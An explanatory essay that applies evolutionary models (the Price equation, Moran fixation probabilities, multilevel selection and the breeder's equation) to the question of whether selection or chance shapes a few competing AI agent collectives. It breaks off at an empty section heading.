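# Selection and Chance among a Few Competing AI Collectives

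## Selection, drift and AI collectives: the background

An AI collective is a set of AI agents that work together under one organisation. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies now sell teams of these agents. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agents divide a goal into tasks, take work from a common list and write to one another directly, mostly under a lead agent. Its example is a team of 16 agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude, that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C.

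Several companies compete to sell teams like this one, and not all of the teams will last. Evolutionary theory describes when unequal survival changes a population in a consistent direction, which is selection, and when it changes the population at random, which is drift. Selection needs enough competitors and generations, and large enough differences in success. The market for AI collectives is young and has only a few leading products.

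Two rival teams of agents might both write software for paying customers. In one, a second agent checks every piece of code before the team accepts it. In the other, each agent adds its code directly. A year later, the team without checks has gone from the market. If customers left because unchecked code kept breaking, the team failed because of how it worked, which is selection. But if its owner went bankrupt over a property deal, the team disappeared by luck, since checking had nothing to do with it. Checking is equally common among the survivors in both cases, so someone who sees only the list of survivors cannot tell which one happened.

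The share of code that a second agent checks is a collective trait. It is a property of the group, unlike speed or skill at arithmetic, which a single agent can have.

Real disappearances are harder to interpret than the invented one. AutoGen was a Microsoft toolkit for building teams of agents, and many companies relied on it. In October 2025 Microsoft released a new toolkit, Agent Framework, and put AutoGen into maintenance mode, in which it still gets bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft wanted to align its several toolkits and give customers a better view of what their agents were doing. The first motive has nothing to do with how AutoGen teams divided their work, but the second might. Some of AutoGen's design may also survive in Agent Framework, which Microsoft presents as the successor to both AutoGen and a sister toolkit,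 Semantic Kernel.

### Selection among groups

The usual statement of natural selection does not mention genes, so it can be applied to software teams. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in a summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Individuals must differ, their differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction, or fitness, and fitness must be heritable, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. Lewontin added that the mechanism of inheritance does not matter, and that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. He also observed that if "population" replaces "individual", the three conditions still describe a process by which some populations become more common than others.

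In group-level selection, the make-up of a population of groups changes because some traits make groups last longer, grow more or found more new groups. This happens among AI collectives when three conditions hold. First, rival teams must differ in some collective trait, such as checking. Second, the trait must affect how long a team lasts, how much it grows or how many new teams come from it. Third, when someone builds a new team on an old team's design, the new team must tend to keep the trait. Biologists measure this third condition by heritability (h²), the share of the variation in a trait that passes from parents to offspring.

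The second condition separates selection from luck. *Grades of Organization and the Units of Selection Controversy* makes this clear by requiring that the variation "create different probabilities of reproductive success". The case of the bankrupt owner doesn't meet this condition, because although his team did worse than its rival, its lack of checks had not lowered its chances.

Reproduction is harder to define for a group than for an animal. Lewontin took it to mean the budding off of new colonies with the same characteristic property as the old one. The closest equivalent among AI collectives is a new team that a company or outside developer sets up on an existing team's plan. The pace of selection then depends on how often whole groups die out or bud. Lewontin expected selection among groups to be weaker than selection among individuals in nearly every case, because a group usually outlives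 many generations of its members. For AI collectives, the relevant timescale is the collective generation, the time successors take to replace a population of groups once.

One of his two documented examples shows what favourable conditions look like. The Australian authorities introduced the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. In later years fewer died, partly because the rabbits had become resistant. But when researchers gave virus from the wild to laboratory rabbits, they found that the virus had also become milder. Mildness brings no advantage to a virus particle inside a rabbit. However, each infected rabbit houses a separate population of virus, and the mosquitoes that carry the virus do not bite dead rabbits. A population that kills its rabbit quickly therefore dies out without founding another, so the milder populations spread.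 Australia had an enormous number of rabbits, each viral population lasted only a short time, and the difference in success between deadly and mild populations was large. AI collectives lack the first of these advantages because there are only a few of them.

Biologists measure a group's success in two ways, which *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies, distinguishes as multilevel selection I and II. In multilevel selection I, a group's fitness is the average success of its members, and selection changes how common different sorts of member are. Suppose that users copy single agents, with their instructions and tools, from one team to another, and that they copy agents from well-checked teams more often because those agents' work looks better. The team is then the environment in which an agent does well or badly. In multilevel selection II, a group's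 fitness is the number of offspring groups it leaves, and selection changes how common different sorts of group are. Some theorists doubt that these are always two separate processes, but the distinction matters when there are few collectives. Five collectives can contain thousands of agents, so multilevel selection I has a large population to act on, even if those agents live in only five sorts of environment. Multilevel selection II has only five units to act on, so the small number of collectives limits it more.

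Even real selection among groups need not produce well-designed groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) contrasts peppered moths with Darwin's finches. Dark moths already existed when industry changed their surroundings, and selection only made them more common. The finches' beaks took shapes outside the ancestral range because each round of selection built on the results of earlier ones. Selection can sort existing types in a generation or two, but accumulating design takes many generations, so a few rounds among a few AI collectives could at most have sorted the organisations that engineers had already thought of.

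### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory late in his career, found a way to write selection down that works for any population, of moths or of companies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a full derivation. In the simplest case offspring have exactly the trait value of their parent, and the equation reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is the value of the trait in each group, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of successors a group leaves divided by the average number for all groups. The change in the average trait equals the covariance (Cov) of relative fitness and the trait. The covariance is positive when groups with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is no such tendency.

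Three imaginary collectives are enough to see it work. The trait is the share of work that a second agent checks.

| Collective | Share checked (z) | Successors | Relative fitness (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.6 − (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.1. So the average share of checked work should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Counting the successors directly gives the same answer. One checks 0.2 of its work, two check 0.5 and three check 0.8, so their average is 0.6.

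When successors differ from their parents, the full equation has a second term, the average of w × Δz, where Δz is the change from parent to successor. Suppose that every new team does less checking than its parent to save money, so that each successor's share is lower by 0.1. The second term is then −0.1, which cancels the effect of selection, so the average share stays the same even though the collectives that check most still leave the most successors.

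Gardner notes that the equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and predicts nothing by itself. It also gives the same 0.1 whether collective C left three successors because its teams did good work or because its owner won a lottery. To separate selection from chance, he replaces the number of successors each group left with the number it could expect to leave, averaged over all the ways things might have gone. Nobody can observe that average for three real collectives, because their history happens only once.

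### Drift, fixation and contingency

Biologists call the part that chance plays drift: change in the frequency of traits that comes from chance differences in survival and reproduction, and not from the traits themselves. Textbook writers often illustrate it with coin tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* prefers an urn of coloured balls, from which a blindfolded person draws a sample. The colours are real differences between the balls, but they have no influence on which balls the person picks. If the person peeked and favoured red, that would be the counterpart of selection. (Philosophers disagree over whether "drift" should name the blind drawing or its results.)

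If an urn holds thousands of balls, half of them red and half blue, a sample of 100 will contain between 40 and 60 red balls about 96 times in 100. A sample of four will be uneven five times in eight, and all four balls will have the same colour one time in eight. To model reproduction, we can refill the urn after each draw in the proportions of the sample and draw again, so that each round stands for a generation. Eventually a sample will be all red or all blue, and the urn will have only that colour from then on. This takes between four and five rounds on average with samples of four, and close to 140 with samples of 100.

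When the balls stand for whole groups, the process is group-level drift. Fixation is the state with one colour left, in which every group descends from one original group or carries its trait. Selection can also lead to fixation, so if every surviving collective checks its work, either selection or drift could be the cause. Either way, fixation removes the variation that selection needs. If all collectives have the same z, the covariance between z and fitness is zero, even if their fitness differs, until somebody introduces a new way of organising a team.

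How fast a population drifts depends on more than its number of members, called the census number. The Hagedoorns, two early writers on drift, remarked in 1921 that usually only a small share of a species' members become parents. Geneticists therefore use an effective number (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually smaller than the census number. If two of ten collectives found nearly all the successors, the ten will drift more like a population of two or three. The same may be true of ten collectives that rely on a single supplier and would fail together.

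Contingency is a related idea. An outcome is contingent if it depends on particular earlier events, so that a rerun of history could end differently. Drift makes outcomes contingent because another blindfolded draw could give a different sample. Selection can also make them contingent, because it can only favour designs that someone has already tried, and the order in which engineers try them may depend on a chance meeting or a budget cut. Microsoft's decision to merge its toolkits was one such event. If the company had kept them separate, AutoGen might still be gaining features, whatever the merits of its way of organising agents.

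### Why a handful is a special case

A trait's selective advantage (s) is the proportion by which it raises its carriers' expected success above that of rivals. In a large population, bad luck affects careful and careless groups alike, so accidents mostly cancel out and a modest advantage shows up in the averages. Among three or four groups, accidents are less likely to cancel out and can obscure that advantage.

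If a lottery assigned one, two and three successors to the three collectives in the table, there would be six possible assignments. In one of them, the number of successors would line up perfectly with checking, as it does in the table, and in three of the six the average share of checked work would go up. A perfect match that looks like selection would therefore appear one time in six by chance alone. With ten collectives and ten different numbers of successors, a lottery would produce a perfect match about once in 3.6 million assignments.

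Repeating the same contest many times could make up for the small number of competitors, but AI collectives have had little time for that. Conductor, an application for running a team of coding agents, launched in July 2025, and by November 2026 one of its makers was half-jokingly calling that date "the distant past". The speed of the field may help a little. Lewontin thought selection among groups was most effective where a group lives about as long as one generation of its members and a few founders can start a new group. Agent products with short lives and small founding teams fit that description better than most animal populations. But small foundings also work against selection, because a new group with few founders can differ from its parent by chance.

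There are four main views of what shapes AI collectives when only a few compete. The first is that with so few groups, drift and accident decide which collectives last, and their organisation hardly matters. The second is that selection works even among a few groups if one way of organising has a large enough advantage. The third is that selection may act on units smaller and far more numerous than products, such as the separate teams that customers set up with one product, so products are the wrong thing to count. The fourth is that design and copying matter most, because engineers can spread a trait through every collective on the market before any of them has died or left a successor.

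## The view that chance dominates when groups are few

The case for chance is mathematical and starts from a model that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024) sets out the classic version. A population has a fixed number of members of two types. At each step one member reproduces and one dies, and the offspring takes the dead member's place. The member that dies is chosen at random, but each member of the first type is r times as likely to reproduce as each member of the second.

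Moran was modelling genes, but the arithmetic works equally well when the members are whole groups. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) apply it to groups in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*. For AI collectives, a birth is a new team built on an existing team's plan, a death is a team's exit from the market, and the fixed population size represents a market with room for only so many teams.

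### One better group among m

Suppose one of m collectives has a second agent check all its code and the rest do not. Checking makes a collective r = 1 + s times as likely to serve as the model for new collectives, where s is the selective advantage. If no other practice is invented, eventually either every collective will check its code or none will. The chance that every collective ends up checking is the fixation probability of checking.

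Suppose j collectives check. Their number rises by one when a collective that checks reproduces and one that doesn't dies, and it falls by one when the opposite happens. A rise is exactly r times as likely as a fall, whatever j is. The process is therefore like a game in which a gambler starts with one chip against an opponent's m − 1, is r times as likely to win each round as to lose it, and plays until one of them has all the chips.

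*Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) gives the solution, which works by adding up what each further group contributes to the chance of final victory. Having one checking group instead of none contributes some amount ρ, which is the number we want. The second group adds ρ/r, the third ρ/r², and so on. With all m groups victory is certain, so the contributions add up to 1:

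ρ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(m−1)) = 1

Summing the series gives

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^m)

If checking makes no difference, r is 1, so every group contributes the same amount and ρ is 1/m. With five groups and an advantage of 10%, the series adds up to 4.17, so ρ is 1/4.17, or 24%. The table lists other cases.

| Expected success of the one different group | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
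|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below rivals | 16% | 1.5% | 0.0003% |
| Same as rivals | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% above rivals | 20.4% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% above rivals | 24% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| Twice that of rivals | 52% | 50% | 50% |

The newcomer wins more often among five groups (24% of the time) than among 100 (9.1%) because it starts with a larger share of the market. With a fifth of the market, it would win 20% of the time even with no advantage, so its better organisation adds only four percentage points. Among 100 groups, the same advantage multiplies its chance of winning by about nine, from 1% to 9.1%.

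The comparison is fairer if each type starts with half the groups. The better type then wins with probability 1/(1 + 1/r^(m/2)), where m is the number of groups and r is the better type's advantage as a ratio (1.1 for a 10% advantage). A lasting 10% advantage gives it a 55% chance of winning among four groups, only slightly better than even, and a 99% chance among 100.

A worse group can also win. *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised* (2013) notes that an advantageous mutant has "a higher probability, but no guarantee" of fixation, and that an inferior one will probably, but not certainly, disappear. A single group with a 10% handicap takes over about three times in a million when there are 100 groups, but 16% of the time when there are five, which is nearly as often as a group with no handicap.

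The bottom row of the table shows that chance matters in large populations too. Even a design that doubles expected success fails half the time, because only one group has it at the start, and that group may die before another copies the design. Large populations make up for this by giving a good design more chances to arise again. In a market with five teams, there are few other teams that might try it again.

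### When selection outweighs drift

For small advantages, r^m in the formula is close to e^(m×s), so the balance between selection and drift depends on the number of groups multiplied by the advantage. When m × s is far below 1, the fixation probability is close to 1/m, the value for a trait that gives no advantage. The probability is close to s, regardless of the number of groups, once m × s is far above 1.

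Biologists generally use the effective number instead of the plain count, and say that selection outweighs drift only when Ne × s is well above 1. The exact boundary varies by a factor of about two between models, so a product of 0.8 or 1.5 is largely inconclusive. But with an effective number of five and an advantage of 10%, the product is 0.5, which is too low for selection to outweigh drift in any of the models. To raise the product to 5, the trait would have to double its carriers' expected success. With an effective number of 100, an advantage of 5% would be enough, and with 10,000, an advantage of one part in 2,000.

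Suppose that half the groups have a trait with an advantage of 10%. Over a single generation, selection should raise their share from 50% to about 52.4%. If the effective number of groups is five, chance will typically move the share up or down by about 22 percentage points, roughly nine times as far as selection does. With an effective number of 100, the typical random movement is five points, and with 10,000 it is half a point.

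Over many generations, random changes partly cancel out, while the effects of selection accumulate. A small advantage could therefore prevail if the contest lasted long enough. With only a few groups, one type usually disappears before then.

### How variation runs out

One way to measure variation is the chance that two randomly drawn groups differ in the trait. In the simplest model of drift, a share 1/Ne of this variation disappears in each collective generation, because any two new groups have the same parent with probability 1/Ne, and groups with the same parent are alike.

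With an effective number of five, four fifths of the variation is left after one generation, about half after three, and 11% after ten (0.8^10). A population with an effective number of 100 would still have 90% of its variation after ten generations. Selection weakens as variation is lost, even if the trait matters just as much.

Five real groups can lose variation faster than the simplest model predicts. In the Moran process, some groups happen to survive for a long time and leave several successors, while others die almost at once. After five replacements, five groups will have lost about 34% of their variation on average, compared with 20% in the simplest model. Their effective number is therefore only about two and a half. When a trait that makes no difference does spread to all five groups, it takes 20 replacements on average, or four collective generations.

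New designs can replace lost variety. Suppose each new collective has a one in ten chance of being organised in a way nobody has tried before. With an effective number of five, two randomly drawn collectives would still have the same design about half the time, compared with 4% of the time with an effective number of 100. A growing market would also lose less variety, because more teams would start up than shut down, whereas Moran's population stays the same size. The dispute behind the fourth view is whether engineers invent and copy designs so fast that this loss hardly matters.

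### Traits that cost their carriers something

So far, checking has not affected how well an agent does relative to others in its team. Much of the biological literature concerns a harder case, in which a trait helps the group but harms the members who have it. The standard example is cooperation. A cooperator loses c to give another member a benefit b, while a defector loses nothing and gives nothing. Groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, but within any mixed group the defectors do best.

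Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak worked out how many groups such a trait needs in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). Their population has m groups of up to n individuals. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability that depends on its payoff from the game it plays with the other members of its group, and its offspring joins the same group. When a group exceeds n members, it splits with probability q. Its members then divide at random between two groups, and another group, picked at random, dies to make room. If the group doesn't split, one of its members dies.

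Members of cooperative groups have higher payoffs, so these groups fill up sooner and split more often, even though none of these rules rewards groups directly.

When groups split very rarely, the descendants of a single cooperator among defectors will either die out or take over their group long before it splits. For cooperation to spread through the whole population, they must first take over their own group, and the resulting group of cooperators must then outcompete the other groups. We can test whether selection favours cooperation overall by comparing a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors with a single defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators.

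Inside the group, the contest has n − 1 steps. At each of them a cooperator pays c, and it also has one cooperating partner fewer than a defector does, because it cannot receive its own help. Over all the steps, this puts cooperators behind by (n − 1)c + b. Among groups, the contest has m − 1 steps, and at each of them a group of cooperators is ahead by b − c. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, these amounts simply add up, and selection favours cooperation if

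(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b

Rearranged, this is the condition in the paper:

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2)

With ten members per group, the benefit must be more than 1.2 times the cost if there are 50 groups, 4.3 times if there are five, and 11 times if there are three. With two groups, no benefit is large enough, because cooperators gain b − c among groups and lose more than b inside them. The model therefore needs at least three groups when splits are rare. Larger groups also raise the required ratio. If each group had 16 agents, like the team that wrote the C compiler, five groups would require a ratio of 6.3.

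Two groups can be enough when groups split often, because a cooperator's descendants then do not need to take over their group first. A group that divides while it is still mixed can, by chance, produce two very different halves. If five cooperators and five defectors divide at random into two groups of five, then about one time in five, one half gets at least four of the cooperators. That half then grows faster. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), which models the splitting and extinction of groups separately from the births and deaths of individuals, similarly finds that the more randomly members scatter when a group splits, the more groups differ and the more cooperation evolves.

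Group-level selection needs differences between groups, which drift inside groups creates and drift among groups wears away. In a model with Moran processes at both levels, *Individual-based models under various time-scales* (2019) finds that "reducing random fluctuations inside each group strongly hinders response to selection at group level".

Migration has the opposite effect to splitting. A defector that moves into a group of cooperators can take it over, and the population then loses a cooperative group without any contest among groups. For large numbers of groups and members, Traulsen and Nowak give the condition as b/c > 1 + z + n/m, where z is the average number of migrants that leave a group during its lifetime. One migrant per lifetime raises the required ratio by one, so with 50 groups of ten it rises from 1.2 to 2.2.

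Passing the threshold means only that a cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral type would be. With five groups of ten, a single neutral individual's descendants take over the population 2% of the time. A cooperator whose benefits just exceed 4.3 times its costs will take over slightly more than 2% of the time, so it will still nearly always disappear. Having few groups therefore raises the benefit a costly trait needs in order to be favoured, and leaves its fate mostly to chance even when it is favoured.

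### More populations than breeders

The biologist Egbert Leigh had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *When does the good of the group override the advantage of the individual?* (1983). He considered a trait that harms individuals as much as it helps their populations, and found that selection among populations can prevail only if there are more populations than effective breeders within each one.

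The loss of variation roughly explains why. Mutation supplies variation inside each population, and drift among N breeders removes a share 1/N of it in each generation, so it builds up in proportion to N. Because each population drifts in its own direction, the variation lost inside populations reappears as differences between them. Drift among M populations removes a share 1/M of those differences in each generation of populations, so they build up in proportion to M. Populations live longer than individuals, so the differences have more time to build up, but selection among populations acts less often. These two effects cancel, so the result depends on how M compares with N.

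Leigh added two conditions, both of which keep populations different from one another. Populations must exchange no more than about one successful migrant in a population's lifetime, because migrants make populations more alike. Each new population must also usually have a single parent population. If colonists come from several, the new population will be close to the average of its parents, and the differences between them will be lost.

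These conditions are hard for most animals to meet. A monkey species with 20 breeding adults in each troop would need more than 20 troops, and almost no young adults could move between them. However, Leigh's condition assumes that the two levels of selection are about equally strong. If a trait helps the group much more than it harms its carriers, fewer groups are needed, just as a high b/c lowers the number required in Traulsen and Nowak's formula.

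### Later models with a limited number of groups

Cooney and colleagues modify Traulsen and Nowak's model so that selection can differ in strength within and among groups. In most of their paper they assume infinitely many groups, which removes drift among groups. Cooperation then survives if competition among groups is strong enough relative to competition inside them. Competition among groups must be stronger when defectors have a larger advantage inside cooperative groups, when cooperative groups have a smaller advantage over uncooperative ones, or when few groups are highly cooperative at the start.

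An appendix covers the case of a finite number of groups, where the only possible final states are all cooperators and all defectors. Selection among groups must again pass a threshold before cooperation is more likely than defection to take over. The threshold rises with the number of members in a group and falls with the number of groups, as in the 2006 model. It becomes infinitely high if cooperative groups do hardly any better than the others.

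Most of these models let every group compete equally with every other. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, place the groups on a ring, where a new group replaces one of its parent's neighbours. Cooperative groups then tend to have cooperative neighbours, so they often displace other cooperative groups, and cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost. With two or three groups the ring makes no difference, because every group is next to every other. With four or more, the required ratio is always higher under local competition. A very small market avoids this disadvantage, although in this model too cooperation is easier with more groups.

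Spatial arrangement can also help cooperators. In the 2026 model of splitting and extinction, members play a cooperation game within their group, and groups play one against each other. Cooperators lose at both levels without any spatial arrangement, but can persist under a range of conditions with it. So whether local competition hurts or helps depends on how groups interact.

Other models show that a few groups can still change the outcome. De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026), in *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, simulated 1,000 types of microbe living in up to 120 places, either in one population or divided among two, three, four or six groups that occasionally split. With groups, the most common type changed more often. There were also more pairs of types in which the common one keeps the other out, and fewer pairs that can live side by side. Both effects grew with the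 number of groups. These results count against the crude view that anything that happens among six groups must be noise. But they give little support to directional selection on group traits, because dividing the population favoured pairs in which the winner depends on which type got ahead first.

Dividing a population into groups can even reduce cooperation. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models groups that never replace one another. Players meet repeatedly, mostly imitate successful members of their own group, and occasionally imitate an outsider. When cooperation brings small benefits, the divided population cooperates more than an undivided one of the same size, because outsiders imitate members of cooperative groups. When the benefits are large, it cooperates less, because each player competes in a small population, where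 keeping others' payoffs low is a good way to outperform them. Strategies that do this prevent cooperative groups from forming. AI collectives that learn from one another without dying out would be closer to this model than to Moran's.

A large number of groups does not always help either. In the 1970s the biologist William Hamilton described groups that form at random, last for less than a generation and then dissolve into a common pool. In *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, Fontanari and Santos (2024) show that rare cooperators decline in this model if members reproduce by copying and a cooperator gets nothing back from its own contribution. Their share shrinks by a fraction c in each generation, however much they help others and even with infinitely many groups. Cooperation can evolve in the same model if each offspring needs two different parents, but copied software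 does not reproduce that way. AI teams that a lead agent assembles afresh for every job from a common pool would be much like Hamilton's groups. The existence of thousands of such teams would not by itself show that selection among them could support a trait that puts its carriers at a disadvantage.

### Teams without internal competition

The main objection to using this literature is that Leigh's condition and Traulsen and Nowak's both concern traits that put the members who have them at a disadvantage within their group. In a team of agents, there may be no such disadvantage. Suppose a company runs ten copies of an agent and tells them all to check one another's work. No copy can displace the others by skipping its checks, because the company decides how many copies run and what their instructions are. Checking still takes computing time, but that burden falls on the whole team, so it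 is already reflected in the team's success relative to its rivals.

Biologists take this point seriously. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, which describes experiments on Japanese quail, lists conditions under which group selection is most effective: groups are small, their members are close relatives, migrants are rare, and no members of a failed group go on to breed in new groups. Most biologists think that animals seldom meet these conditions. Some go further and hold that group selection works only where selection inside groups is negligible. A team of identical copies under one operator comes closer to meeting all these conditions than almost any group of animals.

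For such a team, the contest inside the group drops out of Traulsen and Nowak's calculation, and (m − 1)(b − c) only has to be greater than zero. Any trait that does the team more good than harm has better odds than a neutral one, even with two teams on the market and however many agents each has. Leigh's comparison of populations with breeders no longer applies, because the agents are not competing to breed.

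The objection doesn't affect the result about drift among groups, which doesn't depend on conflict inside the group. If one of two teams is 10% better, it wins 52% of the time. If one of five is 10% better, it wins 24% of the time, as before. Central control may even reduce variation. Identical copies don't diverge as members of an animal group do, so differences between teams have to come from the people who design them.

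Competition inside a team could also return. Suppose a lead agent gives more work to the agents that finish fastest, and the operator replaces slow agents with copies of fast ones. An agent that skips its checks will finish sooner and be copied more, even if the team's code gets worse and customers leave. Checking is then a costly trait in the biologists' sense. With five teams of 16 agents, there are fewer teams than agents per team, so Leigh's condition fails. In the 2006 model, the benefit of checking would have to be more than six times its cost.

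## The view that strong selection works even with few groups

In a Moran process with five groups, a 10% advantage hardly helps a newcomer, but doubling its expected success raises its chance of taking over from 20% to 52%. The small number of AI collectives may therefore matter less than it seems, provided that some ways of organising a team are much better than others. We can use a formula from animal breeding to calculate how much better they would have to be.

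### The breeder's equation for groups

The formula is

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average trait value of the groups that leave successors and that of all groups. Groups that leave more successors count for more in the first average. The response, R, is the change in the average trait value of all groups from one generation to the next. Both are measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is roughly a group's typical distance from the average.

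Heritability, h², links the two. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* defines it as the slope of a line relating offspring's trait values to their parents'. If parents ten points above the average have offspring five points above it, h² is 0.5. According to *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level*, a study of flour beetles, the response of whole populations to group selection is also directly proportional to their heritability.

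Suppose five collectives have a second agent check 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of their work. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 14 points. If only the two that check most leave successors, in equal numbers, the parents average 65%. That is 15 points above the overall average, so S is about 1. With an h² of 0.5, the successors keep half of that lead and check 57.5% of their work on average.

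Even the milder S of 0.3 requires large differences in success. In this example, the collective that checks 70% of its work would have to leave about two and a half times as many successors as the one that checks 30%, with the others in between.

### When the response outruns drift

Drift also moves the average. Suppose each generation descends from Ne parent groups picked at random. In units of squared standard deviations, the inherited part of the differences among groups has a variance of h², so the average of Ne random draws has a variance of h²/Ne. Variances from separate generations add up, so the total after t generations is h²t/Ne, and drift has typically moved the average by the square root of that, √(h²t/Ne).

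Over the same t generations, selection moves the average by h²St. A reasonable test is whether this is more than twice the typical distance due to drift, because drift alone gets that far in the favoured direction only about one time in 44:

h²St > 2√(h²t/Ne)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

t > 4/(Ne h² S²)

With an h² of 0.5 and an effective number of five, selection passes the test after about 18 generations if S is 0.3, and after fewer than two if S is 1. The table gives the number of generations needed in other cases, rounded up, with h² still at 0.5.

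| Selection differential (S) | Ne = 2 | Ne = 5 | Ne = 20 | Ne = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 160 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The case for strong selection rests on S being squared in the formula. Doubling the effective number of groups halves the wait, but doubling S cuts it to a quarter. Five groups under strong selection can therefore change more predictably than 100 under weak selection.

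However, the formula assumes that new differences among groups replace the ones that drift removes. If nobody invents new designs, both selection and drift slow down as the variation runs out. With an S of 0.3 and an effective number of five, the total response levels off at less than one standard deviation, while the spread due to drift levels off at about 0.7. Selection therefore never passes the test in this case, though with an S of 1 it still passes within two generations.

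The table also treats S and Ne as independent, but they are linked when groups are few. Selection lowers the effective number because some groups leave more successors than others. About 14 groups have to compete for five parents to contribute equally and still average one standard deviation above the mean. If only five compete, and the trait follows a bell curve, keeping the best one gives an S of about 1.16 but pushes the effective number towards one. Keeping the best two gives an S of 0.83 and an effective number of about two. Both take about six generations instead of two, and keeping the best four takes 24.

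Even six generations is optimistic if only the best group survives, because its traits are then fixed and selection stops until somebody changes one of the new groups. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, the report on quail, warns that selecting entire families works by eliminating the others, which also makes it unsustainable because each round leaves fewer families to select from.

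### Beetles, cress and poultry

Biologists have been selecting whole groups in the laboratory since the 1970s. In work published in 1976 and 1977, Michael Wade kept dozens of small populations of flour beetles. In one treatment he started each new round with beetles from the largest populations, and in another with beetles from the smallest. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, populations averaged 178 beetles in the first treatment and 20 in the second.

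Charles Goodnight ran a smaller experiment, described in his review *Multilevel selection* (2005). Each treatment had nine populations of 16 cress plants. In one treatment, he kept the three populations with the largest leaves and let each found three new ones. In another, he kept the three with the smallest leaves, and in a third he picked three at random. Selection among the nine populations had a significant effect. That agrees with the formula, because the best three of nine are about one standard deviation above the average. With three parents and an h² of 0.5, three generations should be enough.

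Goodnight lists 12 laboratory studies of group selection, all of which found a significant response, often far larger than classical models suggest. He gives two main reasons. Early models mixed the members of the successful groups before forming new ones, which removed the differences between groups, whereas most experimenters kept groups intact. The models also added up the effects of individual genes and left out interactions among members.

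Another of his experiments shows how important interactions between species can be. He selected among communities of two flour beetle species for high or low population size or emigration in one of the species. All four traits responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared. When he paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration came back but those in population size did not. For population size, selection had favoured a combination of two particular strains, which could not have been found by picking the best beetles one at a time.

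William Muir found something similar in hens that shared cages and pecked one another, sometimes to death. Survival got worse when he selected individual hens, but when he selected whole families for survival and egg production, deaths became rare and the birds kept nearly perfect plumage. At first the heritability he calculated from the response was above 1, meaning that the offspring improved by more than their parents' lead over the average. This is possible because a hen's genes also affect her cage-mates, and selecting families passes on those effects. Much of an AI collective's organisation consists of effects that agents have on one another, so copying a whole team could preserve advantages that picking the best individual agents would miss.

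In the quail experiment, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel selected for body weight in 24 cages of 16 birds. They ranked each bird by its own weight and that of its relatives. In one treatment, relatives shared a cage, so the ranking also reflected how well the whole cage had done. In the other, they spread relatives across cages, which removed the group component. Over 18 rounds, or between three and four full generations, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round with relatives together and by 0.13 grams with relatives apart. In the later rounds, 6.6% of birds died when relatives were together and 8.5% when they were apart.

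Theory had predicted gains of 1.8 and 0.1 grams, reasonably close to the observed gains. But the researchers appear to have followed only one population under each treatment, so some of the tenfold difference could be due to drift between the two populations.

### Random control lines

To measure how much of a change is drift, experimenters set up control lines in which they choose the parent groups at random. A control line has the same number of groups as a selected line, and the same number leave successors, so it drifts just as fast. If several control lines differ from one another by as much as the selected lines have changed, the apparent response may be luck. Experimenters can also use control lines to detect changes in conditions. In the sixth round of the quail experiment, weights dropped sharply because of a bad batch of vitamins. Both populations had eaten the same feed, so the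 researchers could remove the effect by comparing the two.

Bashey and Lively used such lines in *Group Selection on Population Size Affects Life-History Patterns in the Entomopathogenic Nematode* (2009), a study of a worm that infects caterpillars. They selected for the number of young worms that emerged from each caterpillar. In each of three experiments, they selected five lines for high numbers and five for low. In every round, each line infected 20 caterpillars, and the worms from only one of those caterpillars founded the line's next round.

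After four rounds, only one experiment had produced a significant difference between high and low lines. In another, the high lines led for the first two rounds but then lost their lead. Both experiments that failed also had five control lines, which never differed significantly from the selected lines. Choosing one group in 20 is severe selection, so low heritability is a likely explanation. In the breeder's equation, the response is S times h², so if h² is close to zero, even a large S will produce little response.

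### Microbial communities

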